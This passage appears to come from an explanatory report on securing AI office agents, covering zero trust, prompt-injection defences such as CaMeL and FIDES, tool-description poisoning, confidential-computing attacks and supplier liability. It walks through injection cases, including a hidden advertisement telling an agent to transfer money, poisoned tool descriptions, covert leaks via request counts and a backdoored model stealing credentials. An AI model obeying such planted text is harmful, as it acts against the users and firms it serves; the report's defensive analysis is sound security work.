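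Expiry dates would probably have been the easiest of these controls to add. Most of the records in the bucket were from 2025, so credentials that expired after a month would mostly have stopped working before the attack in autumn 2026. The first control is less certain to have helped. If the attacker had used the key from a machine inside Fireworks, they would have passed a location check, much as Uber's alerts failed to distinguish the attacker from Fireworks.

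### When every check passes and the action is still harmful

Suppose an intruder has taken over the printing company's mailbox and sends a quote with a higher price and a new bank account. The assistant searches for the quote, finds this one and accepts it, so the company has agreed to pay the intruder. The employee was allowed to ask, the agent was allowed to search and reply, and the task needed both actions, so every call is in *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *K*. The reply also goes to the right address.

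Authentication can establish which account sent a message, but not whether its contents are true or safe to act on. Rose and colleagues limit their zero trust tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners, because an organisation can't impose its policies on the public. An agent that reads mail from strangers takes in text from people those tenets don't cover.

Shi and colleagues call the wider problem a trust-authorization mismatch. A system typically fixes an agent's permissions when the agent logs in, but how far the agent can be trusted with them changes with each text it reads. For example, an agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes, but it can also collect password reset links. In another of their examples, an advertisement on a web page contains an instruction, invisible to people, to transfer money. The agent is allowed to read the screen and open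 the banking application, so each permission check passes.

Actions that are permitted individually can also be harmful in combination, which Chu regards as typical of attacks on agents. A decision point that evaluates each call separately may allow the agent to read a contract and then send an email, without detecting that the email contains the contract. The decision point could track earlier calls, and the tenets allow policies based on past behaviour. But somebody would still have to write a rule that blocks this email without blocking emails in which an employee intends to send a contract.

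To deal with the mismatch, Shi and colleagues propose scoring each action before allowing it:

trust in the agent's information and plan / risk of the action ≥ threshold.

For the hidden advertisement, they score the information 0.09, the plan 0.3, and the transfer 1.0, the highest risk. The ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5, so the system stops and asks the user. They chose these numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure them.

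If trust scores can't exceed 1, as the paper's examples suggest, this example is flawed because its settings would stop every transfer, even one the user clearly requested. An action with a risk of 1.0 could never have a ratio above 1, which is short of the required 1.5. Stopping every transfer may be sensible, but a company could do that without calculating trust scores.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. An enforcement point can still refuse a forbidden call when the agent makes it, so zero trust doesn't depend on predicting the call. Harmful calls that the rules permit are a more serious problem.

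National cyber agencies seem to accept that access control can't solve the whole problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries issued jointly in May, treats risks from an agent's behaviour separately from risks from its privileges. The Directorate's summary of the guidance (2026) advises organisations to control agents' privileges strictly, introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

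### Delay, administration and approval prompts

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checks have to be balanced against availability, usability and cost. Automatic checks probably add little delay. If a task takes 30 tool calls and each check takes a twentieth of a second, the checks add 1.5 seconds. If a person takes ten seconds to approve each call, the same task takes five minutes longer.

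Administration is likely to be a bigger burden than delay. A company with 40 tools, 10 staff roles and 15 kinds of task has 6,000 combinations to consider. Default rules can cover most of them, but someone has to update the rules when a tool gains a feature or an employee changes jobs. If the rules are too strict, staff will ask for exceptions or connect tools of their own. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older network defences during the transition.

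Approval prompts can reduce the number of rules an organization has to write, but they may be a weak safeguard when malicious calls are rare. An employee who sees 100 prompts a day will see about 25,000 in a working year. If one is malicious, she could approve them all without reading them and be right 99.996 per cent of the time. She would also have almost no practice at recognizing the malicious one. This arithmetic doesn't show how often real users of agents approve harmful calls, and Rose and colleagues list the user's experience of zero trust among the subjects that need more research.

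Approval prompts are therefore probably best kept for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting files or publishing something. The prompt should show the actual recipient, amount and attachments, not the tool's description of the action.

For everything else, the company needs to be able to notice a mistake and stop it. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for explicit limits on what agents may plan and do by themselves, with logs of their actions and a way to halt them. For example, the office assistant could be allowed to find the quote and draft the acceptance, but not send it. The employee could then read the whole email before deciding whether to send it, though she would still have to notice that the bank account had changed.

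## Can an agent use a tool's output without obeying it?

An employee who reads each draft before the assistant sends it may catch the effect of a hidden instruction, but it would be better if the instruction had no effect. Developers can attempt this in three main ways. They can train the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads, filter out suspicious text before the model reads it, or design the assistant so that outside text can't determine its actions.

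### Training the model

Developers train models against injection by giving them many examples in which a web page or tool result contains an instruction, and rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks this training has made attacks much harder.

Developers report their results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 card, which compares several models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The table also includes results for two older Claude models, from VentureBeat and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

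| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same benchmark | 0.5% in one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Same benchmark | 16.5% within 15 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
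| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | None in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks, also from Gray Swan | 4.7% in one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the failure rate would be below about 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

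TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77 per cent of those hidden in content that an agent processed. A customer therefore needs to know how attacks are likely to arrive. An office assistant mainly faces the hidden kind.

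Independent tests suggest that good results are far from universal. Shaikh and Montaruli, for example, found that models differed widely in how well they resisted poisoned tools. Fixed benchmarks may also miss new attacks, so researchers hold competitions in which people try to invent them. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers to publish a study of one such competition.

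### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who can email a company 100 times would probably succeed, even though the developer could truthfully say that the model resists 99 per cent of attacks. The chance is the same if the attacker sends one email to each of 100 companies and doesn't care which one is compromised.

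Real attempts aren't independent. If they were, a success rate of 4.7 per cent per attempt would mean that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because the average combines scenarios where attacks succeed quickly with others where every attempt fails. A customer therefore can't calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and has to rely on the developer or an outside tester to measure it.

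Few developers had published detailed prompt-injection results by mid-2026. VentureBeat's comparison shows that Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Results can also vary greatly with the kind of use. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time, even with additional safeguards.

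Willison discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Filtering suspicious text

A filter checks text before it enters the context and blocks or removes anything that looks like an attack. Some filters search for fixed patterns, and others are models trained to recognise injections.

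Shaikh and Montaruli built a pattern-matching scanner that applies the checks usually recommended for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 per cent). Stricter patterns would probably catch more attacks but also reject more harmless descriptions.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* how researchers easily got past published filters and similar defences by adapting their attacks to them.

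Training and filters are still worth having because they require no change to how an agent works and probably stop most careless attacks. The disagreement is over whether to rely on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that defences centred on the model are unlikely to be dependable against a powerful adversary, and that engineers should design the whole system to stay secure when its model fails. A small chance of failure may be acceptable in an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it is much less acceptable in one that pays invoices, because an attacker has a reason to keep trying.

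### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that a model may obey hostile text and limits what an attacker can achieve if it does. The design therefore doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like this one: "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address and the document's name are in the meeting notes."

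1. A planning model receives the employee's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch(name)
send(document, address)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
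3. A separate model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name. This quarantined model has no tools, so if the notes contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, it has no means of doing so.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it keeps a label that says so. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
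5. Before running the last line, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. Suppose the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is already on the list, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the employee.

Suppose somebody who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own. The program stays the same because the planning model wrote it before anyone opened the notes. But it now uses the wrong address, and without labels the assistant would send the document to the attacker. Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern of 2023, had this flaw because it separated the two models but didn't track where values came from. In CaMeL, the unfamiliar address fails the check.

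The separation also reduces the data a vendor receives. The planning model needs to be capable, so a company might rent it. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the company's own machine may be enough. The vendor that hosts the planning model would then receive the employee's requests but none of the mail or files.

### CaMeL's cost and its gaps

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging applications, with attacks planted in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

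Seven percentage points is a fairly small loss, but some requests don't suit the design at all. If the employee says "do whatever the notes ask of me", nobody can write the program without reading the notes. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a paper by 11 researchers who deliberately accept this kind of limit, preventing an agent from attempting arbitrary tasks in exchange for better security.

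CaMeL restricts where values may flow but does not guarantee that they are true. If an attacker changes the document's name in the notes to that of another document Bob may read, every check can pass and Bob gets the wrong file. Likewise, a false figure in a report can reach the employee through an accurate summary of that report.

Information can also leak indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. The program never sends the number, but anyone who can see the site's access log can learn it by counting the requests. A limit on repetitions would reduce the leak.

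Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Whenever a policy can't settle a case, the employee gets another approval prompt. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles to think through such policies.

For a company that connects other firms' tools, the most important gap may be the tool descriptions. The planning model has to read them to write its program, so a poisoned description could corrupt the plan. Kolluri and colleagues confirm that CaMeL treats tools as trusted and leaves tool poisoning out of scope.

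### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data and hides untrusted text from the planning model. But FIDES plans one step at a time, and the planning model can read hidden text. If it does, the whole context becomes untrusted, and the agent can no longer take actions with serious consequences unless someone approves them.

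A label can list the people who might have written a piece of data and those who may read it. If the agent makes *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*),
readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a budget. The assistant may send a summary of both documents only to Ben and Chloe, who may read both. If an outsider might have written part of the contract, the outsider also counts as a possible writer of the summary.

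Under its two main rules, FIDES allows an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it, and allows data to go only to people entitled to read it. The second rule can't prevent an injection, but it limits the damage. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless, so a company would also have to check the links in answers to stop an attack like EchoLeak.

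Some tasks depend on a small fact inside untrusted text. For example, the employee may ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if any of her last three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the emails and return only "yes" or "no". An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but a "yes" or "no" cannot contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the planning model to act on the answer.

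Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. But when there was no attack, FIDES with checks completed only 50 per cent of tasks, averaged over the four applications, compared with 84 per cent for the ordinary agent. An ordinary agent with the same checks completed 42 per cent.

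Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o figures. Part of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES should block. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, also raised completion in the travel application from 41 to 68 per cent.

The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues applied the untrusted label to every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. If an employee saves an outsider's notice in a folder that the company labels as trusted, FIDES will treat the notice as trusted.

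### What later designs gained and lost

*SPA* (2026) combines planning in advance with labels. Its checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 runs to none, but completed tasks fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. About half of all attempts ended because the agent needed to use a tool's untrusted output in an action that required trusted data. Progent, a less strict system, applies a set of rules to each tool's calls. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while completed tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent may still matter if an attacker can keep trying.

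Kolluri and colleagues object to how studies usually measure the usefulness an agent loses to security restrictions. The studies compare a restricted agent that never asks for help with an undefended agent that acts freely, but real products usually ask for approval before serious actions. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking. FIDES completed 50.1 per cent without asking, because its labels showed that many actions were safe. PRUDENTIA, the researchers' extension of FIDES, completed 59.1 per cent by telling the planning model the rules so that it could plan around them.

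PRUDENTIA can also ask the employee to endorse a whole piece of text. If an email contains ten jobs for the assistant, she can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. This saves effort, but her approval also covers any hostile instruction she misses.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the model has already failed. In its tests, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool call themselves after the agent's first legitimate call. The system's permission limits blocked every attempt to send data out across 609 combinations of task and attack, but lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points. Because this result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, the approach might also help against a backdoored model.

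Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model writes out all the likely branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could still misuse the plan without adding any action to it. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could make the agent follow the branch for closing one, which would take it to the attacker's site.

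COBRA, the system in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), restricts values as well as steps. It checks web requests and MCP calls, where it can determine what an action does, but many other applications have no comparable point where it can check actions.

A restrictive design can also cause new errors. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that an agent may invent an answer when a defence blocks the information it needs. For complex tasks, developers so far seem to have to choose between accepting some vulnerability and losing substantial usefulness. *Environment Steering* (2026) makes the same assessment.

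### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler limit without tracking every value. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered that November, says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

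If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the company needs some other reliable check.

The office assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' email, searches private files and sends replies. The company could remove one by letting the assistant read only colleagues' messages, keeping it away from private files, or having it write drafts that an employee sends. To steal a contract, an attacker needs the assistant to read the attacker's text, reach the contract and send it out, so removing any one of these stops the attack.

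The rule is easy to check but crude. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it reads hostile text and can delete files or publish messages. An agent that can't act can still give the employee a false account number. The limit on a session also gives little protection if the agent saves hostile text in its memory and reads it in the next session. And if a supplier's tool description counts as untrusted input, which it probably should, connecting any outside tool gives the agent one of the two properties the rule allows.

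### TRUSTDESC: descriptions from the code

CaMeL and FIDES restrict what tool results can do but accept the supplier's tool descriptions. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's code.

1. It finds the parts of the code that the tool can actually run. In one example, a shared search function can filter papers by year, but the tool that calls it never supplies a year. That part of the code can't run for this tool, so TRUSTDESC leaves it out.
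2. A language model writes a description from the remaining code. TRUSTDESC first removes comments and shortens long names, because a dishonest supplier could use either to mislead the model.
3. TRUSTDESC turns the description's claims into small tasks, runs the tool on them and removes any claim that fails.

This method can deal with exaggeration as well as hidden commands. Ye and colleagues describe two real tools for looking up programming documentation, one of which is advertised as having the "highest quality" and "freshest context". Models sometimes chose it even when the user had asked for the other one. A filter for malicious instructions would not flag such praise.

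The researchers tested the new descriptions on 208 tasks with 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Agents completed 4.3 per cent more tasks on average than with the original descriptions. Each new description took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents to produce.

The results against bad tools were mixed. Agents chose a weakened version of a tool 18.8 per cent of the time when Ye and colleagues disabled one of its main functions, and 14.5 per cent when they disabled two. When they removed its security checks instead, agents chose it 41.6 per cent of the time, perhaps because a missing check is harder to spot in a description than a missing function. In another test, attackers put misleading names in the code and revised them over 15 rounds. Their success rate stayed between 44.7 and 67.4 per cent. Ye and colleagues take the lack of a steady rise as a sign of resilience, but the rate was high from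 the start.

TRUSTDESC also assumes that the code is trustworthy. It could accurately describe a tool that openly sends its input to a supplier's server, but the supplier could still misuse that input. The company also needs access to the code, and if the tool runs on the supplier's machines, the company may have to trust the supplier that the published code is what runs there. LiteLLM's October release showed that published source and distributed software can differ even when the vendor is honest.

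Using TRUSTDESC for tool descriptions and CaMeL for tool results would remove much of a supplier's influence over the planning model. But the supplier's code would still produce the results and receive whatever the agent sent it.

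## Which trust remains, and who bears the risk?

Even if the office assistant uses CaMeL and rewritten tool descriptions, the company still depends on whoever built those defences and wrote their policies. Each of the other controls also lets the company trust some parties less, but only by trusting another party more, and that party is often a vendor too.

| Control | Whom the company can trust less | Whom it must trust instead | What happens if that party fails |
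|---|---|---|---|
| One login service for staff and agents | Each application's own password system | The identity provider | An intruder can log in as anyone, and the later checks pass |
| A ruling on each request | Machines inside the network | The policy engine's maker and administrators | The engine grants requests it should refuse |
| Signed software | Download sites and networks | Whoever can use the signing key | Malware arrives with a valid signature |
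| Confidential computing | The host's staff and its cloud provider | The chip maker | The host can read data that the hardware reports as protected |

In 2023, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read mail at more than 20 organisations. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because Microsoft's mail service accepted the forged tokens as genuine. As with zero trust, moving trust from a tool to whatever checks it is usually still an improvement. But somebody has to supply the checker, and, as Thompson argued about compilers, its users have to trust that supplier.

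### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A host normally has to decrypt a customer's request to run the model. Confidential computing runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that the host can't read the decrypted request. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts this part's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for CPUs, and NVIDIA has a similar mode for GPUs, which do most of a language model's calculations.

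The customer can't see the machine, so it relies on remote attestation, in which the hardware reports what code is running:

1. The processor starts an isolated virtual machine and computes a hash of its software.
2. The customer sends a new random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor returns a signed report, Sign(*sk*, hash ‖ number ‖ *pk*), where ‖ means joining end to end. The signing key *sk* should exist only in a genuine chip. The software inside has just made the public key *pk*.
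4. The GPU returns its own report. For NVIDIA's Hopper generation, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), this lets the customer verify that the chip is a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode.
5. The customer checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hash with the one it expects.
6. If everything matches, the customer encrypts its request so that only the software holding the private half of *pk* can read it.

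How much protection this gives depends on the hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Large models usually need several GPUs, though, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a remaining gap when customers share a group of linked Blackwell GPUs. A customer can check each GPU's mode, but the attestation doesn't cover the program that manages the links, its settings or the routes it sets up.

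### What a customer still has to believe about the model

The model weights are often in a separate file from the virtual machine's software, so the software has to hash them too and include the result in the attestation report. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest further properties of generative models, but it assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware is sound and does not cover physical attacks.

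If the model is open, the customer can compare the reported hash with the hash of its own download. With a closed model, the developer supplies the expected hash, so a match shows only that the host is running what the developer intended.

In both cases, the customer still has to trust that the weights contain no backdoor, that the developer described the training data honestly, and that the model resists hidden instructions as well as its test results suggest. One of the poisoned *SilentCall* models could run in a trusted execution environment with a valid attestation report and still steal credentials through a tool call. Somebody also has to read the code that the hash identifies, because attested software can still log requests.

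Confidential computing would probably not have prevented the losses at Fireworks' customers, because it protects data during processing, and the published accounts describe stolen keys and stored files.

### Attacks on the hardware

*Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the TEE.fail attack, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The device sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always looks the same. The researchers recorded the encrypted entries of a table that the processor uses for signing, then recovered the key by watching which entries the processor looked up while it signed a report.

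They could use that key to sign reports for a machine with no protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own. The key came from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", so a customer who insisted on the latest security updates would still have accepted the forgeries.

No repair is likely soon. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a known, secure data centre, and advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". Because the attack requires physical access, it matters little to customers who worry mainly about remote intruders, but those who wanted protection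 from the host's own staff must trust that staff again.

Other attacks need only software. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) write in *FABRICKED* that AMD's design requires the customer to trust the hardware, its microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor), the firmware of a security coprocessor, and the customer's own virtual machine. The host controls the firmware that starts the computer, and the design treats that firmware as untrusted. The researchers altered it so that some of the coprocessor's writes to memory never reached the table that keeps the host out of customers' memory. Without a correct table, the host could read and change that memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100 per cent in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* (2026).

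In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) reach a similar result by making the coprocessor work with out-of-date data. They confirmed the flaw on two AMD processors, and AMD accepted that it was in scope. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes another software attack on AMD's protection. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a weakness that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD checked microcode signatures. This weakness could let an attacker load malicious microcode.

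These research demonstrations don't show how often anyone attacks real customers this way, or that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues turned to AMD partly because Intel's checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, which made it infeasible to analyse. Confidential computing still makes data on a host harder to steal, but a valid report doesn't prove that nobody at the host can read a customer's requests.

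### A small firm with a hosted model or its own

Suppose a firm with 30 employees and one part-time administrator must choose between renting a model from a host and running an open-weight model on its own office server.

| What the firm needs | Hosted model | Open weights on its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Weights without a backdoor | Trust the developer | Trust the developer and anyone who has since converted or altered the file |
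| The advertised model | Trust the host, or test its answers | Check the file's hash |
| Private requests | Trust the host, its staff, its cloud provider and its retention settings | Trust the administrator and the server's security |
| Safe software around the model | Trust the host's choices | Trust the authors of the inference program, its dependencies and the GPU drivers |
| Prompt repairs | Trust the host's engineers | Trust the administrator to notice and install them |
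| A service that keeps working | Trust the host not to fail, withdraw the model or raise its price too far | Trust one server, or buy a spare |
| Sound hardware | Trust the host's chip makers | Trust the firm's chip and server makers |
| Harmless mail and tool results | Trust the tool suppliers and everyone who sends mail | The same |

A firm that runs the model itself no longer has to trust a model host, which is a real gain for privacy. But the last row doesn't change, and other rows add new suppliers. LiteLLM's malicious releases, for example, reached companies that ran the gateway on their own machines. If the firm rents a GPU server instead of buying one, it has to trust a cloud provider again.

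A good host can employ people to watch for intruders at night and can repair a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A part-time administrator can do neither. If *p* is the yearly chance of a breach and *L* the loss it would cause, the firm is safer running its own model only if

*p*(own) × *L*(own) < *p*(host) × *L*(host).

If the host has a 2 per cent chance of a breach and the firm's own server has a 5 per cent chance (both figures are invented), the firm's server is safer only if a breach there would do less than 40 per cent as much damage as one at the host. It might do more, because an intruder on an office server may be able to reach the firm's other machines.

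On the other hand, a host with thousands of customers is a more valuable target, so *p*(host) may be higher than one would expect from its security team's skill. The firm also becomes dependent on the host. If the firm has adjusted its instructions and tests to one model, moving to another takes work, which weakens the firm's bargaining position when the host changes its terms.

For ordinary office mail, a careful host is probably safer for this firm. The firm might still use a small local model for a few very sensitive documents, as long as somebody maintains it. But if thousands of firms each make this sensible choice, they may end up with the same host and be breached together.

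### JPMorgan's complaint

This concentration is one of the main complaints in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), by Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of JPMorganChase. The letter argues that companies can often buy software only as a hosted service, which leaves them dependent on a few large providers. Over three years, incidents at the bank's suppliers had forced it to act quickly, in some cases by cutting a supplier off.

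Opet's other main complaint is how these services connect to a customer's systems. Companies used to keep outside connections away from their internal data, but a modern service may hold a token that gives it direct access. The letter's example is an AI calendar service with read-only access to company email. A year later, the breach at Vercel began with an AI office tool that held a token for an employee's account.

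Opet asks suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their controls work, instead of annual checks, and tells customers to reject these connections until better ones exist. The letter recommends confidential computing, software that customers host themselves, and services that run in the customer's own cloud account. All three reduce what the supplier can see, though TEE.fail has since weakened the case for confidential computing.

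JPMorganChase's later statement, *Modernizing third party risk management*, also calls for giving suppliers less data by default and better checking that they delete it. Such a check could have helped Notion confirm whether Fireworks deleted the data it received.

A bank this large can put pressure on its suppliers. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), updated that December, sets the minimum controls they must meet. The bank also works with smaller vendors to reduce concentration, according to American Banker's *The Most Powerful Women in Banking, No. 5, Lori Beer, JPMorganChase* (2025). This may reduce concentration less than it seems to, because small vendors often rent from the same large clouds. The firm with 30 employees normally has to accept a host's standard terms or go elsewhere.

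### The dispute over Cursor's extensions

LayerX, a security company, found that any extension installed in Cursor can read the programmer's API keys and session tokens. Cursor keeps them in an ordinary database file on the programmer's computer and doesn't stop extensions from opening it. An extension presented as a colour theme could copy the keys and send them elsewhere without warning the programmer or asking permission. LayerX rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity.

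According to LayerX, Cursor acknowledged the issue but replied that users are responsible for defining their own trust boundary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) also attributes this position to Cursor, but doesn't quote the company. Cursor had not fixed the flaw by 28 April 2026.

Cursor's position has some merit, because a program on an ordinary computer can usually read most files belonging to the person who runs it, so a malicious extension could steal plenty of other things. LayerX recommends moving the keys to the operating system's protected storage and isolating extensions from it. Moving the keys might not be enough on its own, because on Windows, for example, programs running under the same account can generally read that account's stored credentials.

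But users can't define a boundary if the software gives them no way to enforce it. A programmer can decide whether to install an extension, but can't allow it to change colours while denying it access to keys. Choosing carefully may not help much either. Network Security Magazine reports that in October 2026 Cursor's own marketplace served the altered Claude Code extension as a legitimate update. The public analyses don't suggest that this malware used the flaw LayerX had found.

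Cursor shut down and rebuilt its marketplace and provided repair scripts, but users had to do much of the clean-up themselves. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) lists Cursor's advice to disconnect the computer, run the repair script, replace every credential that had been on the machine, and rebuild the whole system if users couldn't be sure it was clean. Removing the extension was not enough, because the malware had installed other files.

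### Who pays?

Software contracts commonly limit a vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Under such a limit, a firm that pays a host €10,000 a year and loses €200,000 in a breach would bear at least 95 per cent of the loss.

The limit also affects how much the vendor spends on security. Suppose the host has 1,000 such customers, and a new control would lower the yearly chance of a breach affecting all of them from 3 to 1 per cent. The expected benefit to customers is

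0.02 × 1,000 × €200,000 = €4 million a year,

but the host's expected payments fall by only

0.02 × 1,000 × €10,000 = €200,000.

If the control costs €1 million a year, it is well worth having, but the host would lose money on it unless it also expected a breach to drive customers away. Fear of losing customers may well be a stronger incentive than liability.

Vendors have reasonable arguments for limiting their liability. A host that charges €10,000 can't know whether a customer's files are worth €200,000 or €20 million, but the customer can. Without a limit, the host would have to raise its prices or risk bankruptcy after one large breach, and customers of a bankrupt host might recover very little. Large buyers often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches.

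A customer can't use a contract to pass the duties it owes its own users to a vendor. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides how to use personal data generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the authorities. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A vendor that handles data for that company must notify it of a breach "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no number of hours, so customers need to put a deadline in the contract. Fireworks took nine days to tell Notion about the second theft.

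Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify affected residents of a breach within 30 days, with extra time if they need it to establish the breach's extent. Uber notified the state's attorney general 32 days after Fireworks' warning, but 28 days after establishing that the attacker had reached drivers' information. Whether a company meets a fixed deadline can therefore depend on which date the count starts from. Either way, Uber had to write to the drivers, although the stolen credentials were Fireworks'.

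### European law in December 2026

Three EU laws divide the responsibility for security between suppliers and customers.

| Law | Duties that apply in December 2026 | Duties that come later | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and secure the models. | Security, logging and oversight for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Detailed security duties for most ordinary office assistants |
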